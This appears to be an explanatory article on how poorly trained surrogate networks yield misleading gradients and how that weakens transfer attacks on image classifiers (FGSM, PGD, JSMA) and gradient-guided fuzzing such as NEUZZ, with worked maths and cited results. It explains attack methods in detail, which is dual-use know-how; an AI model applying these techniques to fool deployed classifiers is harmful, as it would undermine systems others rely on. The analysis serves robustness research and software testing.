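# Unreliable gradients from poorly trained surrogate networks, and their effect on gradient-guided attacks

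## What is a surrogate network, and how does an attack use its gradient?

A surrogate network is a neural network used in place of another system whose gradient is unavailable. Attackers use surrogates to fool image classifiers, and engineers use them to find security bugs in ordinary software. Both groups use the surrogate's gradient, which describes how small changes to an input would alter the output, to decide how to change the input. They then try the changed input on the real system. This works only to the extent that the two systems respond similarly to small changes. A poorly trained surrogate may respond quite differently, and its gradient can then lead to useless changes. In image classification, however, some half-trained surrogates produce stronger attacks than fully trained ones.

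The target is the system under attack or test, which may be a trained model or an ordinary program. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) defines a surrogate as any model whose parameters the attacker can access and on which the attacker generates adversarial examples. These are slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong. Software testers use "surrogate" more broadly, for any differentiable model that stands in for the target. Transfer occurs when an input crafted on the surrogate succeeds against the target.

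The attacker uses the surrogate to compute an input gradient. For a model f, an input x with correct label y, and a loss L that measures how wrong the model's answer is, this gradient is the vector ∇ₓ L(f(x), y). It has one entry per input element, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that element increases. The attacker computes it with backpropagation, the same method used in training to work out how to change the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the attacker differentiates with respect to the input. Some methods differentiate one of the model's outputs rather than its loss.

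### Why the target's own gradient is out of reach

Backpropagation requires a model's parameters, which owners of commercial classifiers rarely publish. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to query it. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker without the parameters can instead use a public model built for the same task or train a new one, sometimes on the target's answers to queries.

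Even full access to an ordinary program's code gives no useful derivative. If a file parser checks whether the first byte equals 127, changing that byte from 40 to 41 has no effect on the result, and neither does almost any other change. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes the function that maps inputs to bugs as mostly flat plateaus with a few very sharp transitions. A network that predicts the program's behavior from the input bytes is smooth, so it has a slope even where the program is flat, but that slope comes entirely from the network's fit. Researchers can't check it against a true gradient, as they could with an image classifier, so they can judge it only by the inputs it leads to.

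(Research on spiking neural networks uses "surrogate gradient" for something else: a smooth stand-in for the derivative of a neuron's all-or-nothing spike, which makes it possible to train the spiking network itself.)

### One signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest way to use an input gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

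x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any element. The attack moves every element by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

A linear model with weights w shows why such a crude step works. Changing the input by η changes the model's score by w · η. If each element of the input can change by at most ε, the score rises most when every element changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n elements and an average weight magnitude of m, the score then rises by εmn. Doubling the number of pixels in an image therefore doubles the effect, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same step to work on them.

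Consider a surrogate with three inputs, which computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5 and turns it into a probability for class A with the logistic function. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) belongs to class A. Its score is 0.4, so the surrogate gives class A a probability of 0.60. With the usual logarithmic loss, the input gradient is −(1 − 0.60) times the weights. A step with ε = 0.1 looks like this:

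| Element | Input | Weight | Gradient of loss | Sign | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3 | −1.20 | − | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.80 | + | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.20 | − | 0.1 |

The new score is −0.15 and the probability of class A falls to 0.46, so the surrogate no longer predicts class A. The third element moved as far as the first, although its gradient is six times smaller, because FGSM uses only the sign of each element's gradient. Whether the target's prediction also changes depends on the target's weights, which the attacker never sees.

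For logistic models like this one, the signed step is the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. In a deep network, the gradient changes over the course of the step, so a single long step only approximates the most damaging change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, rather than to find the smallest change that would fool the network.

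### Repeated projected steps

The obvious refinement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test of a classifier's robustness:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. If an element has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. FGSM is the special case with one step and α = ε.

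This search is dependable when it uses the target's own gradient. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final loss hardly varied between runs. They conjectured that no other method restricted to first derivatives would do much better. The attack is weaker without the target's gradient. Their hardened classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks that used its own gradient and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

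Extra attack steps on a surrogate do not necessarily help. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, crafted attacks on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, for 1,000 pictures at a budget of 16/255 and tried them on other models. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that each model got wrong. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which are built quite differently from ResNet-50.

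| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

Going from one step to ten doubled success on the surrogate but lowered it on all four of these targets. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, attribute this kind of failure to overfitting, in which the altered input comes to exploit quirks that only the surrogate has. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps' gradients, raises success on the targets slightly above its one-step level. An attack can overfit to a surrogate even when the surrogate is well trained, so this problem is separate from a surrogate overfitting its training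 data.

### Changing only the highest-ranked elements

FGSM and PGD change nearly every element a little. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, did the reverse and changed a few elements a lot. Their method, usually called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), uses the derivatives of the model's outputs. Let Fⱼ be the output for class j, and t the class that the attacker wants the model to choose. For each input element i, the attacker computes

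aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ  and  bᵢ = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other classes j

and gives the element the score aᵢ · |bᵢ|, or zero if aᵢ is negative or bᵢ is positive. A high score means that raising this element pushes the model toward class t and away from the rest. The attacker raises the top-scoring element by a fixed amount, recomputes everything, and repeats until the model answers t or the number of changed elements hits a limit. A mirror-image score finds elements to lower.

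Few single pixels met both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues ranked pairs of pixels instead. In their example, one pixel has derivatives of 5 and 0.1 and fails the second condition, while another has −0.5 and −6 and fails the first. Their sums are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions. On a network that read handwritten digits, the attack reached the chosen wrong class 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784.

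In the three-element example, JSMA would choose the first element, and lowering only that element by 0.14 is enough to change the surrogate's prediction. JSMA therefore depends on how the surrogate ranks the elements, especially the highest-ranked ones, whereas FGSM depends on the gradient's signs across the whole input. PGD also depends on the signs, but it recomputes them at each step as it moves away from the original input.

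### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program automatically by running it on a very large number of generated inputs and looking for crashes. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) describes the usual loop. The fuzzer picks a seed, which is an existing input, and mutates it, for instance by flipping a bit or deleting a block of bytes. It runs the program on the result and keeps the new input as a seed if it reached new code. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, has 32 such mutations and picks among them with fixed probabilities. AFL++ detects new code by adding instructions to the program that record edges, the jumps from one block of code to another. *ROSA* (2025) explains that each edge has its own byte in a coverage map, and that this byte starts at zero and goes up by one each time the program takes the edge. A coverage bitmap is a simplified version of this map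 that records only whether each edge was reached.

This feedback helps a great deal even when the mutations are random. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old document on the original AFL, reports a trial on the program GNU patch in which blind mutation reached 265 edges and mutation that kept inputs with new edges reached 2,070. The feedback doesn't show which bytes of a seed to change, but a surrogate can help with that. A network learns to predict the bitmap from the input bytes. The fuzzer then picks an edge that no input has reached, differentiates the network's output for that edge with respect to each byte, and mutates the bytes with the largest derivatives, as the fuzzer NEUZZ does. As in JSMA, most of the information is in how the derivatives rank the bytes.

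### Measuring the quality of an attack

The standard measure for classifiers is the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the target misclassifies. In a targeted attack, only the attacker's chosen class counts as success. Awad and colleagues instead report the target's remaining accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer. Either measure is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, the most that each pixel may change. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) observes that researchers used to allow 16/255, about 6% of a pixel's range, but have moved to 8/255 or 4/255 because strong attacks succeeded too easily at the old budget. If the attacker may query the target, the number of queries also matters.

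Two attacks with the same budget can also differ in how visibly they damage the image. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, therefore measures image similarity and the total size of the change as well. Both measures depend only on the original and altered images, so they are the same for every target.

Fuzzing researchers count edges reached (coverage) and bugs found. Testers want bugs, but bugs are rare, so coverage is a steadier basis for comparison. When Kitsios and colleagues tested their own fuzzer, it had the highest coverage on 10 of 13 programs, but its advantage over AFL++ in bugs was only four that AFL++ had missed. Researchers can limit each run by time or by number of mutations. Dongdong She and colleagues gave competing fuzzers 24 hours each on real-world programs, but compared different networks inside NEUZZ over one million mutations. Limiting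 mutations is a better test of the gradient, because slow training cannot lower the result.

### Poor training and plain mismatch

A surrogate can be badly trained in several ways:

- Training stops after too few steps, before the network has fitted its data.
- The data are too few, or unlike the inputs on which the attacker will use the gradient. She and colleagues trained on about 2,000 inputs per program, which an hour of ordinary fuzzing had produced, and warned that such data may cover only a small part of a program's behavior.
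- The data contain errors. In a dispute over a later re-evaluation of NEUZZ, She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, blamed its poor results partly on noisy training data and a mistake in collecting them.
- The labels are unbalanced. If almost no training input reaches a certain edge, a network that always predicts "not reached" scores very well and has learned nothing about the bytes that control the edge.
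- The network has the wrong capacity: too small to represent the target's behavior, or so large that it is hard to train.
- The network overfits, and its output depends on accidents of the training examples.

In the ResNet-50 results above, the ten-step attack fooled VGG-16 almost five times as often as ViT because the surrogate resembles VGG-16 more closely. The faults just described don't explain the gap, since the surrogate was the same standard, competently trained model in both cases.

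The training method can also create a mismatch between surrogate and target. Awad and colleagues compared ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, which had learned from inputs altered to raise their loss. Adversarially trained targets kept an average accuracy of 48.09% under attacks from ordinary surrogates, but only 13.16% under attacks from adversarially trained surrogates. For ordinary targets, the averages were 32.88% with ordinary surrogates and 26.58% with adversarially trained ones. More data or longer ordinary training would probably not close such a gap, because the two kinds of surrogate had learned different kinds of function. To show that poor training weakened an attack, an experiment has to keep the architecture and training method fixed and vary only how well the surrogate was trained.

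## Why can a network that predicts well still have misleading gradients?

Training compares a surrogate's outputs with the target's outputs, but an attack uses the surrogate's slopes. A surrogate can have nearly perfect outputs and very wrong slopes. Suppose the target computes f(x) = x and the surrogate computes

s(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The surrogate's output is never off by more than 0.01. Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11, while the true slope is always 1. The surrogate's slope has the wrong sign wherever cos(1000x) is below −0.1, which happens on about 47% of inputs. At x = 0.5, the surrogate's slope is about −7.8, so an attacker who wanted to raise the output would lower x, which would lower the target's output.

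More generally, adding a ripple a sin(kx) to a function changes its output by at most a but its slope by up to ak, so even a tiny ripple can make the slope error arbitrarily large if k is large enough. Accurate outputs limit the error in the average slope over a longer distance, but not in the slope at a single point, which is what backpropagation computes. If every output is within e of the truth, the average slope between two points a distance h apart is within 2e/h of the true average. Over a distance of 0.1, the surrogate above has an average slope between 0.8 and 1.2, which is accurate enough for an attack.

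Even a perfect fit to the training data doesn't determine a network's slopes. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) proves that some network matches any chosen values and slopes at any finite set of points. In one dimension, the constructed network follows a short straight segment with the chosen slope through each point, then returns to zero before the next point. If the values match the training data, a loss that depends only on outputs is zero whatever the slopes are. Which of these networks training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training method. In practice these tend to favor fairly smooth functions, so gradients are usually much better than the worst case.

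### What the approximation theorems guarantee

Neural networks can match a function's slopes as well as its values. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved this in 1990, and Hornik's *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (1991) proved it under weaker conditions. The 1991 result assumes that each hidden unit applies a function that is bounded, not constant and continuously differentiable. A network with one hidden layer can then approximate both a continuously differentiable target and its first derivatives to within any tolerance throughout any closed and bounded region of inputs. Czarnecki and colleagues extended this to networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged.

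These theorems show that a suitable network exists if it can have as many hidden units as it needs, but they don't show that training on outputs will find it. Gallant and White (1992), in *On learning the derivatives of an unknown mapping with multilayer feedforward networks*, proved that fitting a network's outputs by least squares also recovers the derivatives in the limit, provided that the number of hidden units and the size of the training set grow together. But an attacker has one network of fixed size and a limited dataset, and a result about the limit gives no error bound for that case. The result also concerns the best-fitting network, which real training may never reach.

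### Accurate surrogates with inaccurate gradients

Researchers can measure a surrogate's gradient error only if they can compute the target's true gradient, as they can for some physics simulations. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on the same simulations of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below. All four forecast the temperature and velocity well, with average relative errors still below about 0.12 after 100 steps.

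The researchers then asked how the earlier state of the fluid affected the average temperature in one region 20 steps later. They compared each network's gradient with the simulation's. One measure they used was gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The averages are approximate.

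| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative gradient error | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |

Three of the four networks had gradients with a larger relative error than a gradient of all zeros, whose relative error would be exactly 1. The average similarities were still positive, so a small enough step along the surrogate's gradient would typically have moved the target the right way. The second-best forecaster had gradients no better than those of the worst. Chen and colleagues ruled out a fault in backpropagation by checking that each gradient matched its own network's response to small changes, so the errors arose because the networks had learned functions whose slopes differed from the target's.

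Training on outputs alone can also produce accurate gradients. In *Bi-fidelity Design of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Under Uncertainty Using Neural Networks*, Maghazeh, Brewick and De (2026) derived a bound on the error of a gradient used in engineering design. The bound has one term for the surrogate's value error and another for its derivative error, so they warn that accurate prediction is not enough. Yet their network, trained only on values, closely matched both values and derivatives in a model of a solar heating system. The conditions were favorable, with five inputs, a smooth target and roughly 270,000 training points. By comparison, a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs and 50,000 training images.

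On smooth problems like this one, a network's predictions and gradients often become more accurate together. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) reports a network design that fits physics formulas about 2,100 times more accurately, and their first derivatives about 1,400 times more accurately, than ordinary networks.

### Training on derivatives as well

The direct remedy is to include the slopes in the loss. Czarnecki and colleagues call this Sobolev training. With squared errors, the surrogate s minimizes

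Σᵢ [ (s(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² + ‖∇s(xᵢ) − ∇f(xᵢ)‖² ]

The second term would expose the ripple in the opening example, whose mean squared error is only 0.00005 in value but 50 in slope. Czarnecki and colleagues tried the method on seven standard test functions, and it lowered the error on new inputs for six of them, even though they measured only the error in value. The exception was Ackley's function, which is so bumpy that derivatives at a few points revealed little about the rest of the surface, and the method needed more data before it helped.

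*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (Bian and Xie, 2026) tested the method on a task that closely resembles an attack. A program searched for low values of a function without access to its derivatives. It trained a surrogate on the points it had already tried, followed the surrogate's gradient to a new point, and kept that point only if the true function had fallen by enough. This check accepted 70.3% of the surrogate's proposals when the loss included the derivative term and 14.8% when it didn't. The search solved 84 of 117 problems to high accuracy with the derivative term, 66 without it, and 67 with no surrogate at all. The surrogate trained only on values therefore gave the search no overall benefit, although the network and the amount of training were the same.

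An attacker usually lacks the derivatives that this method needs, and having the target's gradient would remove most of the reason for building a surrogate. The attacker could estimate the gradient with finite differences, changing one input element at a time and measuring the change in output, which takes n + 1 queries for n elements. This was practical for Bian and Xie because most of their problems had 16 variables or fewer, but one gradient for one CIFAR-10 picture would take 3,073 queries. Czarnecki and colleagues describe a less demanding version that matches the slope only along random directions. Each direction takes two queries and gives only one number about a gradient with 3,072 entries.

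The estimate also requires a target that returns numerical scores. If the target returns only a class name, a tiny change to the picture almost never changes the answer, so the estimated slope is almost always zero. Similarly, a tiny change to a program's input almost never changes which branch it takes. Sobolev training on such estimates would push the surrogate's gradients toward zero.

Training a network to match true derivatives doesn't always help. In *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained networks to imitate chaotic physical equations one time step at a time, then trained them further to match the equation solver's derivatives. Before this extra training, they measured how many times more each network amplified its own errors than the true equations would have. The extra training reduced long-run error by more than 10% in all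 20 cases where this ratio was 4 or more, but in only 1 of the 34 cases where it was 1.25 or less. Adding random noise to the inputs during training worked about as well. An attacker could do this too, because it needs no derivatives from the target.

### How training faults damage the gradient

An underfitted surrogate has learned only the strongest overall trends. Suppose the target is x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂, with both variables uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A surrogate too simple to represent the product will fit only the x₁ term. Its slope in x₁ is then 1 everywhere, although the true slope, 1 + 1.5x₂, is negative on a sixth of inputs. Its slope in x₂ is zero, so an attack that ranks variables by their derivatives would never choose x₂.

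Underfitting usually causes wrong predictions as well as wrong gradients. If the target's class depends on whether its output is positive, this surrogate predicts the wrong class on exactly the sixth of inputs where its slope in x₁ has the wrong sign. Accuracy can still be high despite these errors when the labels are unbalanced. In Bian and Xie's experiments, halving the network's width and cutting its training steps to a third reduced the number of problems it helped solve from 84 to 75.

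Overfitting makes a surrogate less smooth, meaning that its input gradient changes a lot over short distances. Suppose two training inputs are 0.01 apart and errors in the data make their recorded outputs differ by 0.1. A network that fits both exactly must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere between them, even if the target is flat there. Fitting many such errors produces a rippled surface like the one in the opening example. On such a surface, a direction that raises the loss at one point may lower it a short way along the same step. Bian and Xie suggest that derivative data helps partly by limiting this curvature, but their formal argument assumes that the surrogate fits its data exactly, which they note their own training does not achieve.

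Saturation is different because it may shrink the gradient while leaving its direction correct. Multiplying the weights and constant of the three-input classifier from the previous section by 50 leaves every predicted class unchanged, but it raises the score from 0.4 to 20 and the probability of class A from 0.60 to 0.999999998. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the weights, where p is the probability of class A, so it shrinks by a factor of about four million. Long training tends to enlarge the weights in this way, because larger weights keep reducing the loss once a network classifies its training examples correctly.

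FGSM uses only signs, so in exact arithmetic it would take the same step as before. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, p rounds to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero, and the attack does not move at all. The attacker can avoid this by differentiating the score, before the logistic function turns it into a probability. That doesn't help if units inside the network have saturated too. (Some defended classifiers have the same symptom, which is one form of gradient masking.)

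Almost nothing constrains the surrogate's gradient far from the training data. Bian and Xie bound the gradient error at a new input by the error at the nearest training input plus (L_f + L_m) times the distance between them, where L_f and L_m limit how fast the gradients of the target and the surrogate can change. They also spread a fixed number of training points over larger and larger regions. In the smallest region, with a radius of 0.01, the worst gradient error was typically 5.5% of the size of a typical true gradient. At a radius of 3.2, it was 157%. Once the error at a point is larger than the true gradient there, even a very small step may go the wrong way. Some error remained even in the smallest region because training was imperfect.

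Distance from the training data matters separately in each direction. If the training inputs all lie along a line, they give no information about the target function's slope perpendicular to it. An extreme case occurs in fuzzing, where She et al. pad short files with zero bytes so that all inputs have the same length. If some position holds zero in every training file, the weights attached to it have no effect on the loss, and ordinary training leaves them at their random starting values. The network's derivative with respect to that byte may still be large, but it depends partly on those random weights. Attacks tend to encounter this problem because they create inputs unlike the surrogate's training data. PGD, for instance, computes all but its first gradient at images it has already altered.

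### When the target has no useful derivative

An image classifier has a true gradient, even if the attacker sees only class names. Where a program's derivative is zero or undefined, a surrogate gradient that matched it would be useless.

The approximation theorems don't cover jumps either. Hornik gives the example of a function that is 0 to the left of a point and 1 to the right. A continuous function has only one value at that point, so it is off by at least 1/2 on one side or the other. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, conclude that a smooth model will always differ from the program at its branches, which matter most to a fuzzer. They add that this same error makes a gradient available.

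Bytes take only whole-number values, so a network could in principle match the target program on every possible file up to some length and be smooth in between. Its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the target, would then be perfect. But by the result of Czarnecki and colleagues, its slopes at those files could still be anything.

She and colleagues describe the ideal kind of smoothing as a convolution, which replaces the program's output at each input with a weighted average of its outputs nearby:

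f′(x) = ∫ f(a) g(x − a) da

Here f′ is the smoothed function (not a derivative) and g sets the weights. In the earlier example of a parser that checks whether its first byte equals 127, f is 1 if the check passes and 0 otherwise. With bell-shaped weights, the smoothed function is a hump centered on 127. Its slope is positive below 127 and negative above, so from either side it points toward the value that passes the check, which no derivative of the program does.

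The gradient depends heavily on the width of the hump. If the standard deviation is 40, the smoothed function at byte value 40 is about 9% of its peak height and has a clear upward slope. If the standard deviation is 5, the hump matches the program much more closely, but its height and slope at byte value 40 are both too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. For a target like this, a more accurate surrogate can therefore be less useful for guiding an attack.

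NEUZZ cannot compute this average for a real program, so it trains a network whose slope is meant to be similar. She et al. illustrate the idea with a program that calculates 3^(a+b) and takes one of three branches depending on the result. The bug is in the branch for results between 1 and 2, which requires a + b to be between 0 and about 0.63. Random mutation has found the branches on either side but missed this one. A network trained on the two known branches joins them with a smooth surface, and following its slope from one to the other leads through the gap. This only works if the network fills the gap sensibly, and it has no data there.

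A surrogate gradient is therefore good if it leads to a useful change in the input, such as one that makes the program take a new branch. How exact the gradient must be depends on how the fuzzer uses it. MTFuzz, a successor to NEUZZ, uses gradients only to choose promising bytes and then tries every possible value for each one. In the parser example, it would need only a large derivative for the first byte, and the sign wouldn't matter. Nicolae and colleagues treat the network's prediction accuracy separately from the success of its mutations, which can be measured only by running the program on the mutated files.

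## How much does a wrong gradient cost an attack?

The cost depends on the direction of the surrogate's gradient and on what the attack does with it. Suppose the target's loss is linear over a small region, so that changing the input by δ raises the loss by w · δ, where w is the target's input gradient. An attacker who moves a distance e along the surrogate's gradient raises the loss by

e ‖w‖ cos θ

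where ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ is the angle between the two gradients. No step of that length can raise the loss by more than e‖w‖, so the gradient similarity, cos θ, is the fraction of the best possible gain that the attacker gets. At a similarity of 0.3, which two of the fluid-simulation networks in the previous section had, the attacker gets 30%. Recovering the full gain would take a step about 3.3 times as long.

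The length of the surrogate's gradient doesn't affect the attack, because the attacker chooses the step length separately. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures the error of an estimated gradient only after rescaling it by the positive factor that brings it closest to the true gradient. For the same reason, the fluid-simulation networks' large relative errors would not by themselves ruin an attack.

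Real targets are curved, which makes a bad direction more harmful to the attack. If the target's gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gain is at least e‖w‖ cos θ − Le²/2. This guarantee is largest when e = ‖w‖ cos θ / L, where it equals ‖w‖² cos² θ / 2L. Reducing cos θ from 1 to 0.1 makes that step ten times shorter and the guaranteed gain a hundred times smaller. The guarantee is usually too pessimistic to predict an attack's actual gain, because it assumes that the loss bends downward along the step as sharply as it bends anywhere. The loss of a logistic classifier never bends downward, so the actual gain is at least the linear estimate. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump, in which case no finite L exists.

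### The cost to a signed step

FGSM moves every element by ε, so only the signs matter. An element with the right sign adds ε|wᵢ| to the loss, and an element with the wrong sign subtracts the same amount. Let p be the share of elements with the right sign, counting each in proportion to |wᵢ|. The gain is then

ε (2p − 1) Σ|wᵢ|

The largest possible gain is ε Σ|wᵢ|, so the attacker gets a fraction 2p − 1 of it. This fraction is 10% when p = 0.55 and zero when p = 0.5. When p is below 0.5, the step lowers the loss.

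The three-input surrogate from the first section had weights of 3, −2 and 0.5. Suppose the target's weights are 2, −1 and −1. The surrogate has the wrong sign on the third element, so p = 3/4 and the signed step lowers the target's score by 0.2, half of the best possible 0.4. The gradient similarity is 0.84, so a step straight along the surrogate's gradient would have achieved 84% of the best gain for a step of that length. FGSM loses more because it changes the third element by the full step size in the wrong direction.

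A small fraction of the best gain is often enough to fool a classifier. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran FGSM on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05. They set a randomly chosen 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random, and fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the photographs. About half of the random signs would have been right, so p was about 0.6 and the attack had about a fifth of the best gain. In the linear model, a perfect gradient with ε = 0.01 gives the same gain, so the original budget was evidently much larger than needed for most of these photographs.

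The formula therefore measures how much gain an attack loses, but the effect on its success also depends on how far each input is from the target's decision boundary. An attack with just enough budget to succeed with the true gradient can fail if it loses 10% of its gain, while one with ten times the budget it needs can lose 90% and still succeed.

A surrogate's sign errors can also be more harmful than the random ones in this experiment. Random errors are equally likely on large and small entries of the gradient, but a surrogate that has missed some feature of the target may be wrong on the entries that matter most. A surrogate may also be right on those entries and wrong on the rest. If the entries of w follow a bell curve, the largest 20% by magnitude account for about 44% of Σ|wᵢ|, so getting only those right would more than double the gain from getting a random 20% right.

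Both formulas can be misleading for attacks that change only the highest-ranked elements. Suppose one of the target's 3,072 gradient entries has size 5 and all the others have size 1. A surrogate that gets the large entry right but has random signs on the rest has an expected gradient similarity of only 0.008. FGSM would gain almost nothing from this surrogate, but JSMA or a fuzzer that ranks bytes by their derivatives would still choose the best element first.

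### Why a poor gradient can still beat guessing

The natural baseline is a random direction. In D dimensions, the squared cosines between any direction and D perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so its expected squared cosine with each axis is 1/D. As Cheng and colleagues note, its expected squared cosine with the target's gradient is also 1/D. For a CIFAR-10 image, D is 3,072, so the root-mean-square cosine is 1/√3072, or about 0.018.

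A surrogate with a similarity of 0.1 achieves only 10% of the best gain, but that is still more than five times this baseline. Only about one random direction in 70 million would do as well. Signed steps have a similar baseline. If all entries of w have the same size, random signs give a root-mean-square gain of 1.8% of the best, compared with 10% for a surrogate that gets 55% of the signs right (p = 0.55). That surrogate has about 307 more right signs than wrong ones among 3,072, while random signs typically produce a surplus or deficit of about 55.

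A surrogate gradient's advantage over a random direction grows with the size of the input. ImageNet images have about 270,000 elements in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.002 with the true gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.1 is over fifty times closer by that measure.

The root-mean-square figure makes random guessing look better than it is, because half of all random directions lower the loss and the average gain is zero. An attacker who can query the target can detect a direction that lowers the loss and reverse it. Without queries, the attacker needs a surrogate whose gradient has a reliably positive cosine similarity with the true gradient. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) points out that random vectors all have roughly the same cosine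 with the true gradient, whereas the cosines of different surrogates vary and need more careful estimation.

### Errors over a longer path

Most attacks take many steps, and the surrogate's gradient may be right on some and wrong on others. Let f be the target's loss and s the surrogate's. Moving along any path from x₀ to x₁ changes each loss by the integral of its gradient along the path, so the difference between the two changes is

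[s(x₁) − s(x₀)] − [f(x₁) − f(x₀)] = ∫ (∇s − ∇f) · dx

If the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target differ by at most d everywhere on a path of length l, the changes in their losses along that path differ by at most d × l. An attack that follows the path and raises the surrogate's loss by more than d × l must therefore also raise the target's loss.

This bound can be very loose. The rippled surrogate x + 0.01 sin(1000x) from the previous section has a slope error of up to 10, so over a path of length 1 the bound allows its predicted gain to be wrong by 10. The actual error is at most 0.02, with up to 0.01 coming from each end of the path. The slope errors alternate in sign and almost cancel, but the bound is calculated as if they all had the same sign.

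An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient may find a path along which the surrogate's errors add up. Suppose the surrogate's loss is s = f + r, where f is the target's loss and r is the surrogate's error. The surrogate's gradient is then ∇f + ∇r, so each step increases the error as well as the target's loss. In high dimensions, an unrelated error gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target's gradient. If it is exactly perpendicular and k times as long, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients is 1/√(1 + k²), and only a fraction 1/(1 + k²) of the surrogate's predicted gain carries over to the target. At a similarity of 0.1, the surrogate's loss rises a hundred times as much as the target's.

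Repeated steps can make this worse, because the target may have little left to gain while the error continues to grow. Consider a target and surrogate with two inputs:

f(x, y) = x − x²/2 − y²/2

s(x, y) = f(x, y) + 2y

The attacker starts at (0, 0) and takes small steps up the surrogate. These steps lead in a straight line to the surrogate's highest point, (1, 2).

| Share of the way | Surrogate's value | Target's value | Surrogate's error |
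|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 |

The gradient similarity at the start is 0.45, and the first steps raise the target's value. A fifth of the way along the path, the target's value begins to fall, and it ends far below where it started. The surrogate's value rises throughout, so an attacker who watches only the surrogate has no sign that anything is wrong. The gradients differ by 2 everywhere and the path is 2.24 long, so the path bound allows an error of 4.47, close to the actual error of 4.

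In image attacks, the perturbation budget limits this kind of failure by stopping the attack from moving far. The failure can still occur, as in the first section, where the ten-step ResNet-50 attack transferred worse than FGSM at the same budget. A fuzzer usually has no comparable limit, since it may change a byte to any value.

### Gradient matching in offline optimization

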